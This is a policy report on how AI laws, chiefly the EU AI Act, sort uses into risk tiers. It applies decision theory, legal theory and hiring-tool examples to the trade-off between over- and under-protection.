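# Calibrating Risk Tiers in AI Regulation: How to Avoid Both Over- and Under-Protection

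## How AI laws sort uses into risk tiers, and the two ways to get it wrong

A risk tier is a legal category of AI uses or models that share one set of duties. Lawmakers sort AI into tiers because a single rule would be too strict for a spam filter and too weak for software that helps decide who gets a loan. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* page calls it the world's first comprehensive AI law and draws it as a pyramid, with a few banned uses at the top, high-risk uses below them, then uses that carry only transparency duties, and a wide base of unregulated uses.

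Suppose a company sells a program that compares job applications with the job description and gives a recruiter a ranked list of candidates, which the recruiter can overrule. The program's tier depends first on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider says it is meant for. The provider is whoever develops the system and sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a checklist for companies, adds that intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider describes in its documentation. A general chatbot and a hiring tool can therefore be in different tiers even if they run on the same model, because their providers sell them for different uses. A company that turns the general chatbot into a tool for ranking candidates becomes the provider of a hiring system, with a provider's duties.

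### The tiers of the EU AI Act

Article 5 bans certain practices outright, including social scoring and the mass scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. It does not ban ranking job applicants. But suppose the company adds a video module that infers from an applicant's face or voice how excited or embarrassed they are. Article 5 bans AI that infers emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's guidelines count hiring as part of the workplace. The module would have to come off the market. The ban would not apply if the module inferred the same emotions from a written cover letter, because the guidelines exclude written text. If a shop used the module on customers, it would be high-risk rather than banned. The rule is stricter for employers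 mainly because of the power they hold over workers and applicants.

Companies may sell high-risk AI systems only if the systems meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two routes into this tier. One covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. Such a system is high-risk if the law also requires an outside body to check the product before sale. AI in a surgical robot is the standard example. Ranking software is not a product of this kind, so this route does not cover it.

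The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The entries, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* page gives in full, are quite specific. They include credit scoring but not fraud detection, and pricing of life and health insurance but not of car insurance. Under employment, point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications, so it clearly covers the ranking tool. This is true even though the recruiter can overrule the tool, because the scores are still a primary input to the decision, as the European Commission's *Employment* page explains in its published examples.

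Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system with a listed use from the high-risk tier if it judges that the system poses no significant risk of harm. The system must also do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates traits such as reliability or work performance, can never be exempted.

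The ranking tool fails this test, but similar tools pass. The European Commission exempts a program that extracts information from CVs and files it in a database for recruiters to search. It classes a program as high-risk if it searches CV databases by a recruiter's criteria and returns a shortlist. The two products differ by one feature. The page with these examples describes the exempt program as doing a narrow procedural task but cites the clause on preparatory work. This may be a mistake, and an understandable one, because the conditions overlap. The examples are not binding. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

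No regulator approves the provider's judgement in advance. The provider writes down its reasoning, registers the system, and hands over the paperwork if an authority requests it. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, observe that higher tiers carry more duties, so providers have a reason to argue for a lower one and might even adjust a system's measurable features to reach it. They call this "risk hacking". Their argument is based on incentives and doesn't show how often companies do this.

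Article 50 sets the transparency duties. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it. Organisations that use AI professionally must label deepfakes. If the hiring company adds a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, the applicants must learn that it is a chatbot. This duty adds to the high-risk duties for the ranking function, which is a reason to doubt that transparency is a separate tier. Gasiola and colleagues leave it out and count three levels, while the Commission counts four.

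The Act leaves all other uses unregulated, though it encourages voluntary codes. A program that only flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements falls into this group because it does not select candidates. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many products run, and sorts them by capability.

For the company, the step up to high-risk is the expensive one. A provider with only transparency duties has to design a notice and a marking method. The provider of a high-risk ranking tool must:

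- manage risks throughout the system's life, and train and test it on data that meet quality criteria;
- write detailed technical documentation, build in logging, and design the system so that a person can oversee it;
- run a quality management system and assess the tool against the requirements before sale (for hiring software the provider does this itself, without an outside auditor);
- monitor the tool after sale and report serious incidents.

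The employer who buys the tool also has duties, such as assigning competent staff to oversee it and telling applicants that it is in use. If the tool is moved from high-risk to banned, it can no longer be sold or used. Under *Article 99*, a company that ignores a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The maximum fine for breaching the transparency duties is €15 million or 3%, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

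The tiers do not all apply yet.

| Tier | Example | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Video tool that infers applicants' emotions | 2 February 2025 (two newer bans: 2 December 2026) |
| High-risk, listed use (Annex III) | Tool that ranks applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, regulated product (Annex I) | AI in a surgical robot | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbot that answers applicants' questions | 2 August 2026 |
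| Unregulated | Checker for wording in job advertisements | No duties |

Lawmakers set the two high-risk dates in a 2026 amendment that postponed the original ones; the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

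If a company puts a tool for ranking job applicants on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. So a private employer can buy a ranking tool today that meets none of the high-risk requirements and may lawfully keep using it for years, subject to data protection and discrimination law.

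### Over-protection and under-protection

Over-protection, or a false alarm, means placing a use in a higher tier than its real hazard justifies. People then lose benefits or wait longer for them, and companies waste money on compliance. Under-protection, or a missed hazard, means placing a use in too low a tier, which leads to avoidable harm.

An AI law can over-protect when one high-risk entry covers uses with different levels of hazard. Suppose a small non-profit builds a tool that caseworkers at an employment agency use to suggest suitable vacancies to unemployed people. The European Commission treats systems of this kind as high-risk because caseworkers may rely on them heavily, but it places a very similar tool that jobseekers run themselves outside the listed use. If the agency shows its clients every vacancy anyway and the tool only changes the order, the hazard is small, and the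 non-profit may drop the project rather than assemble the documentation. The same entry also covers agencies where clients see only what the tool suggests, and there the high-risk tier might be right.

A program that ranks prospective tenants for private landlords, using references and rental history, is an example of a missed hazard. It affects people looking for a flat the way the ranking tool affects job applicants, and a biased score can keep someone from renting a home. Annex III covers credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, but not a private landlord's choice of tenant. Unless the program evaluates creditworthiness, its provider has none of the high-risk duties.

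The two mistakes harm different people. The false alarm harms the non-profit and the jobseekers who never get the tool, though the jobseekers don't know it. The missed hazard harms rejected tenants, while the provider and the landlord save money.

Under-protection is easier to notice than over-protection when the harm is physical. A poisonous medicine has victims, a date and an official to blame, whereas a useful product that never reached the market leaves no trace. Under-protection is harder to notice when AI sorts people. The European Commission notes that it may be difficult to assess whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in hiring, and a rejected tenant sees only a rejection. Compliance costs, by contrast, are easy to add up, and companies have trade associations to publicize the total. In AI regulation, the errors most likely to go unnoticed are therefore useful products that were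 never built and discrimination that nobody could prove.

Both definitions depend on a "real hazard" that no one observes directly. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, including harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating that combination in any official document, from the Commission's original impact assessment to its recent guidelines. They read the tiers as the result of two balancing steps. The legislature first weighs a system's potential harm against the legitimate purposes it serves, then weighs the reduction in risk from regulation against the burden on companies and authorities. On this reading, the unregulated tier still contains hazards, but the burden of regulating those uses would outweigh the reduction in risk. A company and a regulator can therefore disagree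 about a tier without either being plainly wrong. Their disagreement is about error costs, which are the losses from false alarms and missed hazards, each weighted by how often it happens.

### Static lists and adaptive designation

Even a good initial sorting of uses into tiers becomes outdated as products and hazards change. A static list of regulated uses is written into law and changes only when the legislature amends it. Adaptive designation lets a regulator, under stated criteria, move uses, products or models into, out of or between tiers without new legislation. With a static list, companies know which rules apply to them, but the list may lag behind events. A regulator with designation power can act sooner, but it can also act on weak evidence or under pressure.

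The AI Act mixes the two. The bans are a static list, and adding two in 2026 took a full regulation of the Parliament and the Council. The eight areas of Annex III are also static, but the Commission can add, change or remove uses within them by delegated act, a rule that it adopts under a power given by a law and that Parliament or Council can block. A new use qualifies only if it is at least as risky as uses already on the list. Tenant ranking could plausibly enter this way, since access to essential private services is one of the areas. An AI companion marketed to lonely teenagers fits none of the areas, so the Commission could not use this power to make it high-risk, however strong the evidence of harm. The exemption filter leaves some of the sorting to providers, who can move their own systems to a lower tier.

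Legislators and governments elsewhere have drawn the lines differently:

- South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, names areas of "high-impact" AI, hiring among them, and the government can add areas by decree.
- Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, assigns each system one of four impact levels according to a scored questionnaire.
- New York City's Local Law 144 has no tiers and regulates a single use, automated hiring tools, for which it requires a yearly bias audit.
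- California's SB 53 ignores uses and singles out developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

This report examines where the lines between tiers should lie while hazards are uncertain, and whether a fixed list or adaptive designation leads to fewer serious mistakes as hazards change. AI laws are too new to settle these questions alone, so the report also draws on decision theory, legal theory, counts of past regulatory errors, and the histories of chemical and drug listing, including natural experiments in which a product changed tier. The evidence on AI itself comes from trials in which people classified real systems, early data from laws in operation, and the record so far of attempts to revise the tiers.

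## Decision theory: when a use belongs in a higher tier

Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, gives a regulator a way to compare the costs of false alarms and missed hazards. Suppose the regulator has to decide about one use of AI. It can leave the use unregulated, allow it with controls like those of the high-risk tier, or ban it. The choice depends on five quantities:

- V, the benefit of the use to everyone who gains from it;
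- H, the harm if the use goes wrong;
- p, the probability that it goes wrong;
- B, the part of H that controls would avert;
- C, the cost of complying with the controls.

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Leaving the use alone is worth V − pH. Imposing controls is worth V − C − p(H − B), because companies pay C and the harm, if it occurs, is smaller by B. A ban is worth 0, since society gets neither the benefit nor the harm.

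### The two cut-offs

Controls are better than no controls when V − C − p(H − B) is greater than V − pH. The benefit of the use, V, cancels, as does pH, which leaves pB > C, or p > C/B. Even a very valuable use therefore merits controls if they cost less than the harm they can be expected to avert.

A regulator should ban a use when the expected harm remaining under controls exceeds the benefit remaining after compliance costs. If V is the benefit, C the compliance cost, p the probability of harm, H the size of that harm without controls, and B the amount by which controls reduce it, a ban is better than controls when V − C − p(H − B) < 0, or p > (V − C)/(H − B).

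Suppose that for the tool that ranks job applicants, V = 5, H = 100, B = 60 and C = 1, all in millions of euros. The first cut-off is then 1/60, or about 1.7%, and the second is 4/40, or 10%. The tool should be unregulated if the probability of harm is below 1.7%, high-risk between 1.7% and 10%, and banned above 10%. At a probability of 5%, for example, the expected net value is €2 million with controls and zero with either a ban or no controls.

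The cut-offs move when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Controls are best above | A ban is best above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 10% |
| Compliance cost doubles to 2 | 3.3% | 7.5% |
| Compliance cost halves to 0.5 | 0.8% | 11.3% |
| Harm doubles to 200 and controls still avert 60% of it | 0.8% | 5% |
| Harm doubles to 200 and controls still avert only 60 | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Controls avert 90 instead of 60 | 1.1% | 40% |

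Higher compliance costs narrow the middle tier by raising the lower cut-off and reducing the upper one. If C reaches 3, both cut-offs are 5% and the tier disappears. In general, the tier exists only if C/B is smaller than V/H. A legislature that makes the high-risk duties too expensive therefore leaves regulators to choose between banning uses and ignoring them. Better controls widen the tier. If they avert 90 of the 100 in harm, a ban makes sense only when harm is fairly likely.

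These results assume that the regulator is neutral about risk, so that a 1% chance of losing 100 million counts the same as a certain loss of 1 million. They also assume that the regulator can add up benefits and harms in money, and measures both against what people would otherwise do. For example, if employers without the tool went back to recruiters who skim CVs, the recruiters' own biases would reduce H.

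### What better information is worth

A regulator rarely knows p. Suppose the evidence on the ranking tool leaves two equally likely values, 0.5% and 12%. The average is 6.25%. At that probability, allowing the tool without controls is worth −1.25, allowing it with controls is worth 1.5 and banning it is worth 0, so controls are the best single choice.

If the regulator could learn p before choosing, it would leave the tool alone at 0.5%, gaining 4.5 million, and ban it at 12%, gaining nothing. Its average gain would be 2.25 million, up from 1.5 million with controls, so learning p is worth up to 0.75 million. This is also the average cost of the regulator's mistakes when it doesn't know p. If p is 0.5%, controls are a false alarm that costs 0.7 million. If p is 12%, they are too weak and cost 0.8 million more than a ban.

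Information about p is valuable only if it could change the best choice. If p were either 3% or 8%, controls would be best in both cases, and a study to determine which was correct would be worth nothing. Regulators should therefore spend their research money on uses that might lie on either side of a cut-off. The information is also useless if nobody can act on it. If the figures are yearly and the legislature needs four years to amend a static list, society loses up to 3 million on this one tool after the facts are known. A regulator with designation power could avoid most of that loss if it reads the evidence correctly.

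### Irreversible harm and irreversible loss of an industry

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator can reverse its choice without loss. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a choice that can't be reversed. No one can restore wild land once it is built on, but land left wild can still be built on later. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, waiting has an extra value, called quasi-option value, which a planner misses by working only from today's best estimate.

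The ranking tool can illustrate how large this value might be. All figures are yearly and undiscounted, and we assume that everyone will learn p after one year. The regulator can allow the tool with controls now, or ban it for a year and then decide. If employers can easily give up the tool later, the regulator should allow it now, because society gains 1.5 in the first year and an average of 2.25 in each later year, while a temporary ban yields the same later gains but nothing in the first year.

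Now suppose that employers reorganise their hiring around the tool and can't reverse the change. If p turns out to be 12%, the regulator can keep the controls but can't remove the tool, which leaves society 0.8 a year worse off. The average gain in later years falls from 2.25 to 1.85, and this difference of 0.4 a year is the quasi-option value of waiting. It outweighs the 1.5 lost in the first year only if there are at least four later years, so only then is the temporary ban better.

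Irreversibility therefore strengthens the case for waiting but doesn't always make waiting the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, make this point in reply to a critic who confused quasi-option value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of preserving the land, which can be negative. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the option value can't exceed the value of information in the whole decision. Here, the two values are 0.4 and 0.75. Some of the results change when people can develop only part of the land.

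A ban can also have irreversible effects. The OECD notes that policy and investment costs may be as irreversible as the loss of benefits. If the developers of ranking tools close or move abroad during the year's ban and never return, the regulator has nothing left to approve. If they stay, waiting is worth 22.5 over the following ten years, and immediate release with controls is worth 20. Immediate release is therefore better if the chance that the industry leaves for good is greater than about 11%. The fear of lasting harm and the fear of losing an industry lead to the same kind of argument, and the choice depends on how likely and how large each loss is.

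How people learn about the harm also matters. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that knowledge comes with time, regardless of how many people use the technology. In their model, a disaster may reveal that a new technology has many harmful uses, and some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk of one. If a regulator starts out 10% sure that the technology is disastrous, and expects a disastrous technology to cause a disaster at a rate of 10% a year, ten years without one reduce that belief to about 4%. The best policy in the model is to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where potential damage is smallest. If regulators can't tax each sector separately, the paper finds that they can still improve outcomes by prohibiting the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the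 risk is low enough, which amounts to a banned tier that shrinks over time.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes this one assumption. In his model, society discovers harms only through real use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If society can reverse adoption, it should sometimes adopt at full scale despite expecting a loss at first, because it can stop once it sees harm. With a benefit of 5, a harm of 100 and a second period that counts 90% as much as the first, the highest acceptable probability of harm rises from 5% to about 9%. (The formula printed in the 2024 draft has a sign error and would give 10%.) If adoption is irreversible, the best choice may be to adopt partially.

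Fisher and Hanemann had anticipated this disagreement. They accepted that the case for some development is stronger when only development produces information. Their example was drilling exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore field holds oil. But they thought research could usually answer questions about environmental damage without any development. AI tools fall between these cases. A provider can check a ranking tool for bias on past applications before selling it, but whether recruiters defer to its scores will only become clear once they use it at work.

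A small trial is often a good compromise. Suppose only real use reveals p, and use by a tenth of employers is enough to reveal it. In the example, a one-year trial with those employers, followed by ten years of informed decisions, is worth 22.25, compared with 20 for immediate full release.

### The precautionary and innovation principles

In political debate, people appeal to principles when they argue about tiers. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, asks whether the two best-known principles contradict each other. That depends on which versions are compared, and the precautionary principle alone has more than twenty definitions. Under the weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong version, from a 1998 conference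 of scientists, lawyers and activists, doesn't mention costs and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The most extreme version bans the activity until science shows that the damage will not occur.

An industry group in Brussels has promoted the newer innovation principle since 2013. Under its weak version, EU institutions should fully assess how a rule would affect innovation. Under an extreme version, speculative worries should never hold back concrete benefits.

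Kaivanto argues that the weak versions of the precautionary and innovation principles are compatible, because each requires the regulator to consider the harm from an error it might otherwise overlook. The precautionary principle draws attention to missed hazards, and the innovation principle to false alarms. The extreme versions are incompatible because each treats one of these errors as infinitely bad.

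He makes this precise with signal detection theory, a statistical method for deciding when noisy evidence justifies action. Scientists study a use and give it a score. Harmful uses score higher on average, but the scores overlap, so the regulator must pick a threshold above which to intervene. The best threshold depends on the probability that the use is harmless times the loss from a false alarm, divided by the probability that it is harmful times the loss from a missed hazard. The smaller this ratio, the less evidence the regulator should need to intervene.

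Suppose the regulator can only allow a use or ban it, with V = 5 and H = 100 as before. A false alarm loses the benefit of 5, and a missed hazard does a net harm of 95. If 1% of such uses are harmful, the expected loss from banning them all is about 5.2 times the expected loss from allowing them all. When the science is weak and the average scores of harmful and harmless uses are only one standard deviation apart, the regulator should ban a use only if it scores at least 2.15 standard deviations above the harmless average. This rule catches about one harmful use in eight. If better tests separate the averages by three standard deviations, the regulator catches 83% of harmful uses and wrongly bans about 2% of harmless ones.

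If the ratio is tiny, almost any result would lead the regulator to intervene, so it should act now, as the weak precautionary principle recommends. If the ratio is huge, almost no result would lead it to intervene, so it should let the use go ahead, as the weak innovation principle recommends. In between, evidence can still change the decision, so Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

The middle range shrinks as the science gets worse. If studies can't distinguish harmful from harmless uses, or if the public doesn't believe them, the range disappears. The regulator should then ban the use whenever the ratio is below 1, which in this example means p is above 5%. Two groups whose cost estimates differ slightly can then reach opposite conclusions, one favoring a ban and the other no rules. Kaivanto sees this as one cause of polarization over AI.

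The model also shows that whether precaution is justified depends on the specific measure, because each measure has its own error costs, including any new risks it creates. For example, when governments phased out CFCs, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, some of the substitutes were toxic in animal tests, and their higher price slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Kaivanto's results assume that costs are finite, comparable, and can be estimated without bias. The threshold figures above also assume bell-shaped score distributions with equal spread.

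### Taxes and sandboxes

Instead of using tiers, a regulator could charge developers for the harm they cause, so that they take that harm into account. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that governments can introduce AI taxes quickly through the existing tax system, but it presents them as a complement to other tools and concedes that AI is hard to define.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) explains why such a tax can fail. Its model has one developer, many identical households and two periods. The developer can sell its algorithm to everyone at once, or test it on a limited group first and then decide whether to release it. Other people bear most of the harm, so without regulation the developer releases too much. If the developer and society agree about the risks, a tax equal to the actual harm fully solves the problem, because the developer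 expects to pay for all the damage and so makes the choice that is best for society.

Developers, however, tend to be more optimistic than everyone else. In the earlier example, suppose society puts the probability of harm at 12% and the developer puts it at 1%. The developer expects to pay 1 million in tax on a benefit of 5 million, so it goes ahead, even though society expects to lose 7 million. The regulator could instead charge the tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. This can prevent a bad full release, but an optimistic developer also overrates what it will gain from a test, so it tests on too many people. To correct for this, the regulator would need to know what the developer really believes. It can't simply ask, because developers would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less tax.

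Limits on liability cause a separate problem. If a company can't lose more than its revenue, it leaves part of the harm out of its calculations, even if its beliefs are accurate.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that a different policy reaches the best outcome in their model even if the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs. When uncertainty is low, the regulator allows full release. When it is high, the regulator permits only a test with a capped number of users, then either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. The policy works because it limits quantities directly rather than through a price. It also works when liability is limited. A tax can achieve the same result only if it rises sharply whenever a developer departs from the best choice, which makes it a quota in practice.

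Regulatory sandboxes are existing versions of the test stage. In a sandbox, a company tries out a product with limited users for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator popularized the term. Kaivanto's model suggests that sandboxes help because a small trial limits the harm from a missed hazard while the regulator learns about the harms of both under- and over-protection.

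The conclusion assumes that the test produces public evidence, that the developer can withdraw the product afterwards, and that the regulator acts in society's interest. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that dominant firms may capture the regulator, that harms are difficult to measure, and that high compliance costs could stifle innovation. A 2023 version of their paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that regulatory approval was not enough and that combining mandatory testing with liability came close to the best outcome. In that version, developers also chose how novel and risky an algorithm to build, and they still built algorithms that were too risky under an approval rule. The 2025 model starts with an existing algorithm, so this problem can't arise. Its case for sandboxes is therefore stronger for products that companies have already built than for decisions about what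 to build.

Sandboxes can also miss some of a product's effects. The economist Raghuram Rajan argues in *AI Doesn't Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation* (2025) that small trials can't show the benefits of products that become more useful as more people join, or what happens when unexpected users adopt them. He also sees a danger in waiting for evidence from the open market, because by the time an industry is large enough to regulate, as with cryptocurrency, it may be powerful enough to write its own rules.

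Kaivanto adds that sandboxes don't suit general-purpose models. Such a model has an open-ended set of uses, some of them malicious, so nobody can list the error costs his method depends on. A sandbox can test a hiring product built on the model, but a successful test provides little evidence about what else people will do with the model.

### Who sets the values, and what to do about rare catastrophes

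The formulas need a figure for H, but under the AI Act's definition of risk the harm may be to a fundamental right, and no market sets a price for losing a job because of one's ethnicity. Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will fight over every number in his model. Some people would refuse to put any price on a right, which in the formulas makes H infinite and lowers both cut-offs to zero. The regulator would then have to ban any tool that might discriminate, even one that discriminates less than the recruiters it replaces. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) recommends moving from technical calculation to public deliberation about the benefits and effects of AI systems, arguing that deliberation copes better with uncertainty and disagreement.

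Defenders of the calculation can answer that any choice of tier implies a valuation. Suppose lawmakers class a tool as high-risk, compliance costs 1 million, and they believe the probability of harm is 0.5%. They have implicitly decided that the controls would avert at least 200 million in harm if things went wrong. Stating that figure lets others challenge it. Kaivanto similarly defends the model as a useful structure for reasoning that regulators shouldn't apply mechanically. On this view, regulators can choose the values through deliberation and use the arithmetic to work out what follows from them.

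The objection that adding up gains and losses hides who gains and who loses is harder to answer. An employer might gain 5 million from a ranking tool while rejected applicants lose 4 million, and the tool would pass under the formula. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the government can redistribute the gains freely. In practice, rejected applicants get no compensation unless they can prove discrimination, so a legislature has good reason to give harms to rights extra weight or to ban some practices without weighing gains against losses.

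Very rare catastrophes pose a different problem for the method, because trials can hardly distinguish between probabilities that call for different tiers. Suppose the ranking tool is replaced by a system that might cause a disaster costing a trillion euros, while V, C and the 60% reduction in harm stay the same. The cut-off for controls falls to about 1.7 in a million, and the cut-off for a ban falls to 1 in 100,000. The system should therefore be unregulated if the true probability is 1 in a million, but banned if it is 1 in 10,000. Even if each deployment carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster, a trial of 1,000 deployments would end without one about nine times in ten.

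One common response is to ignore probabilities below some small threshold. Kaivanto rejects a fixed threshold because a regulator always has to multiply the probability by the loss. But his model allows very small probabilities to be disregarded when the losses are not extreme. Risk neutrality is also doubtful for extinction, since most people would pay far more than the expected loss to avoid it. Acemoglu and Lensman report that in a model by the economist Charles Jones, the decision to use AI that might cause human extinction depends crucially on how averse people are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve their lives. They also acknowledge that their own way of adding up damage may not work for existential risks.

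Their policy of gradual adoption is still the most practical answer in this literature, because it limits exposure while evidence accumulates. But years without an incident are reassuring only if a real danger would probably have caused one by then. For a hazard that might stay hidden for decades, the choice of tier depends mostly on the probability lawmakers assigned to it at the start.

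## Legal theory: why lists and coarse categories misfit

Decision theory supplies cut-offs for one use at a time, each with its own benefit, harm and probability. Lawmakers have to write categories that cover thousands of products, including some that don't exist yet, and no wording picks out exactly the ones whose hazard justifies the duties. Legal theorists call a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses cases its purpose gives reason to cover. A motorway speed limit of 100 km/h is over-inclusive for a careful driver on an empty road and under-inclusive for someone driving at 95 km/h in fog. In a list of AI uses, over-inclusion causes false alarms, such as the high-risk label on a job-matching tool whose users see every vacancy anyway, and under-inclusion causes missed hazards, such as the tenant-ranking program that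 no entry covers.

### Precise rules and open standards

A speed limit is a rule, whereas a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, an open instruction that a court or regulator applies to the facts of each case. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated the choice between them as a matter of cost. A precise rule makes it cheaper for people to learn what the law requires and for courts to settle disputes, but it is expensive to write, misfits some cases, and goes out of date. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore costs more to create but less to apply to each case, so it is the cheaper choice when similar cases recur often.

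Suppose it costs €2 million to research, negotiate and write one entry in a list of AI uses. Checking a product against the entry costs €10,000, while assessing it under an open standard, such as "no significant risk of harm", costs €50,000 in expert and legal fees. The entry saves €40,000 per product and breaks even after 50 products. If companies launch 25 hiring tools a year, the entry has to stay accurate for two years to break even. If they launch only five products a year of a rarer kind, it has to stay accurate for ten. If the entry also puts one product in ten in the wrong tier, at a cost of €200,000 each time, and the standard would make no mistakes, the average saving falls to €20,000 per product and the entry needs 100 products to break even.

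By this reasoning, a list suits hiring software, because many vendors sell similar tools for a purpose that changes slowly. A standard suits AI companions better, at least at first, because the products change within months. The AI Act uses both rules and standards. The entries of Annex III are rules, though some contain vague words. The exemption filter is a standard, and so is the part of Article 5 that bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

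A rule also spreads the cost of finding out how dangerous a use is. If the European Commission studies whether ranking tools discriminate and writes the answer into a list entry, it pays for one study. Under a standard, 200 vendors each have to investigate, and each has a stake in the result. Courts and regulators can reduce this duplication by publishing their decisions, which gradually turn a standard into something like a rule, but the first companies judged still bear the uncertainty.

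Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be, since a rule can be complicated and a standard can be crude. The job-matching tool is wrongly classed as high-risk because the entry is simple. Lawmakers could fix this with a longer rule, under which the tool is high-risk only if clients see nothing except its suggestions. But each refinement takes more work to write, gives companies more to learn, and adds another boundary to argue about. Some misfit is therefore worth tolerating, and it makes sense to add detail where many products fall on the wrong side of a line or where each mistake has serious consequences.

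### Cutting a continuous risk into boxes

Risk varies continuously, but tiers divide it into a few categories. Safety managers have long done the same with risk matrices, grids that assign hazards ratings such as low, medium or high based on their probability and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analyzed these grids mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it sometimes gives the smaller risk the higher rating.

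The simplest case is a two-by-two grid of probability and severity, each scaled from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5. The rating is high if both values are above 0.5, low if both are below it, and medium otherwise. Risk is probability times severity.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | High |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | High |
| C | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 | Medium |
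| D | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.14 | Low |
| E | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.07 | Medium |

A and B have the same rating although A is three times as risky. C is riskier than B but has a lower rating, and D is twice as risky as E but has a lower rating. Reversals like that of D and E are typical of hazards whose probability falls as their severity rises. If probability and severity always add up to 0.75, as they do for D and E, every hazard rated low is riskier than every hazard rated medium, and a manager would do better to choose at random. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. These cases matter for AI because the same product often makes both frequent minor errors and rare grave ones.

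A finer grid reduces the problem but can't remove it, as shown in Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the proofs. Hazards of equal risk lie along a downward-sloping curve, since a hazard twice as severe carries the same risk only if it is half as likely. Cell edges are horizontal and vertical, so they always cut across such curves. Cox's modest test is that every hazard with the top rating should be riskier than every hazard with the bottom rating. A matrix fails this test if a top cell shares an edge with a bottom cell, so a workable matrix needs at least three ratings.

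The AI Act doesn't place uses on a grid, so these theorems don't apply to it directly. Poor resolution also isn't always a fault in a law. Two uses with a 2% and a 9% chance of harm can be treated alike if both merit the same controls. Reversals near a boundary are more serious, because they put the heavier duties on the safer product. Cox's test also suggests a weak point in the Act, which has no rating between a CV program that files information, with no high-risk duties, and one that returns a shortlist, with all of them.

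### The step in duties

Tiers also have an economic justification, since much of the cost of compliance is the same for small and large firms. If documentation costs €1 million, that is €10,000 per customer for a firm with 100 customers and €100 for a firm with 10,000. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, modelled laws with lighter requirements for smaller firms. They showed that when compliance has such economies of scale, tiers can leave some people better off than a uniform rule would, and nobody worse off.

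But a sharp step in duties also gives firms a reason to stay just below it. Suppose the maker of the CV filing program considers adding a shortlist, which would move the program into the high-risk tier and cost €1 million in compliance. The shortlist would bring €1.5 million in total benefits, of which the company would capture €0.6 million. Even with the required controls, it would cause €0.2 million in expected harm. Society would gain €0.3 million from a compliant shortlist, but the company would lose €0.4 million, so it doesn't build one.

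The company might instead add a "relevance" column that recruiters can sort by, and still describe the program as a filing tool. Recruiters would use the column as a shortlist, and applicants would face the same hazard without the controls. But some avoidance is good. A firm that removes an emotion-reading module to escape the ban in Article 5 has done what the legislature wanted. Avoidance is a problem when the feature that triggers the duties is not the one that causes the harm.

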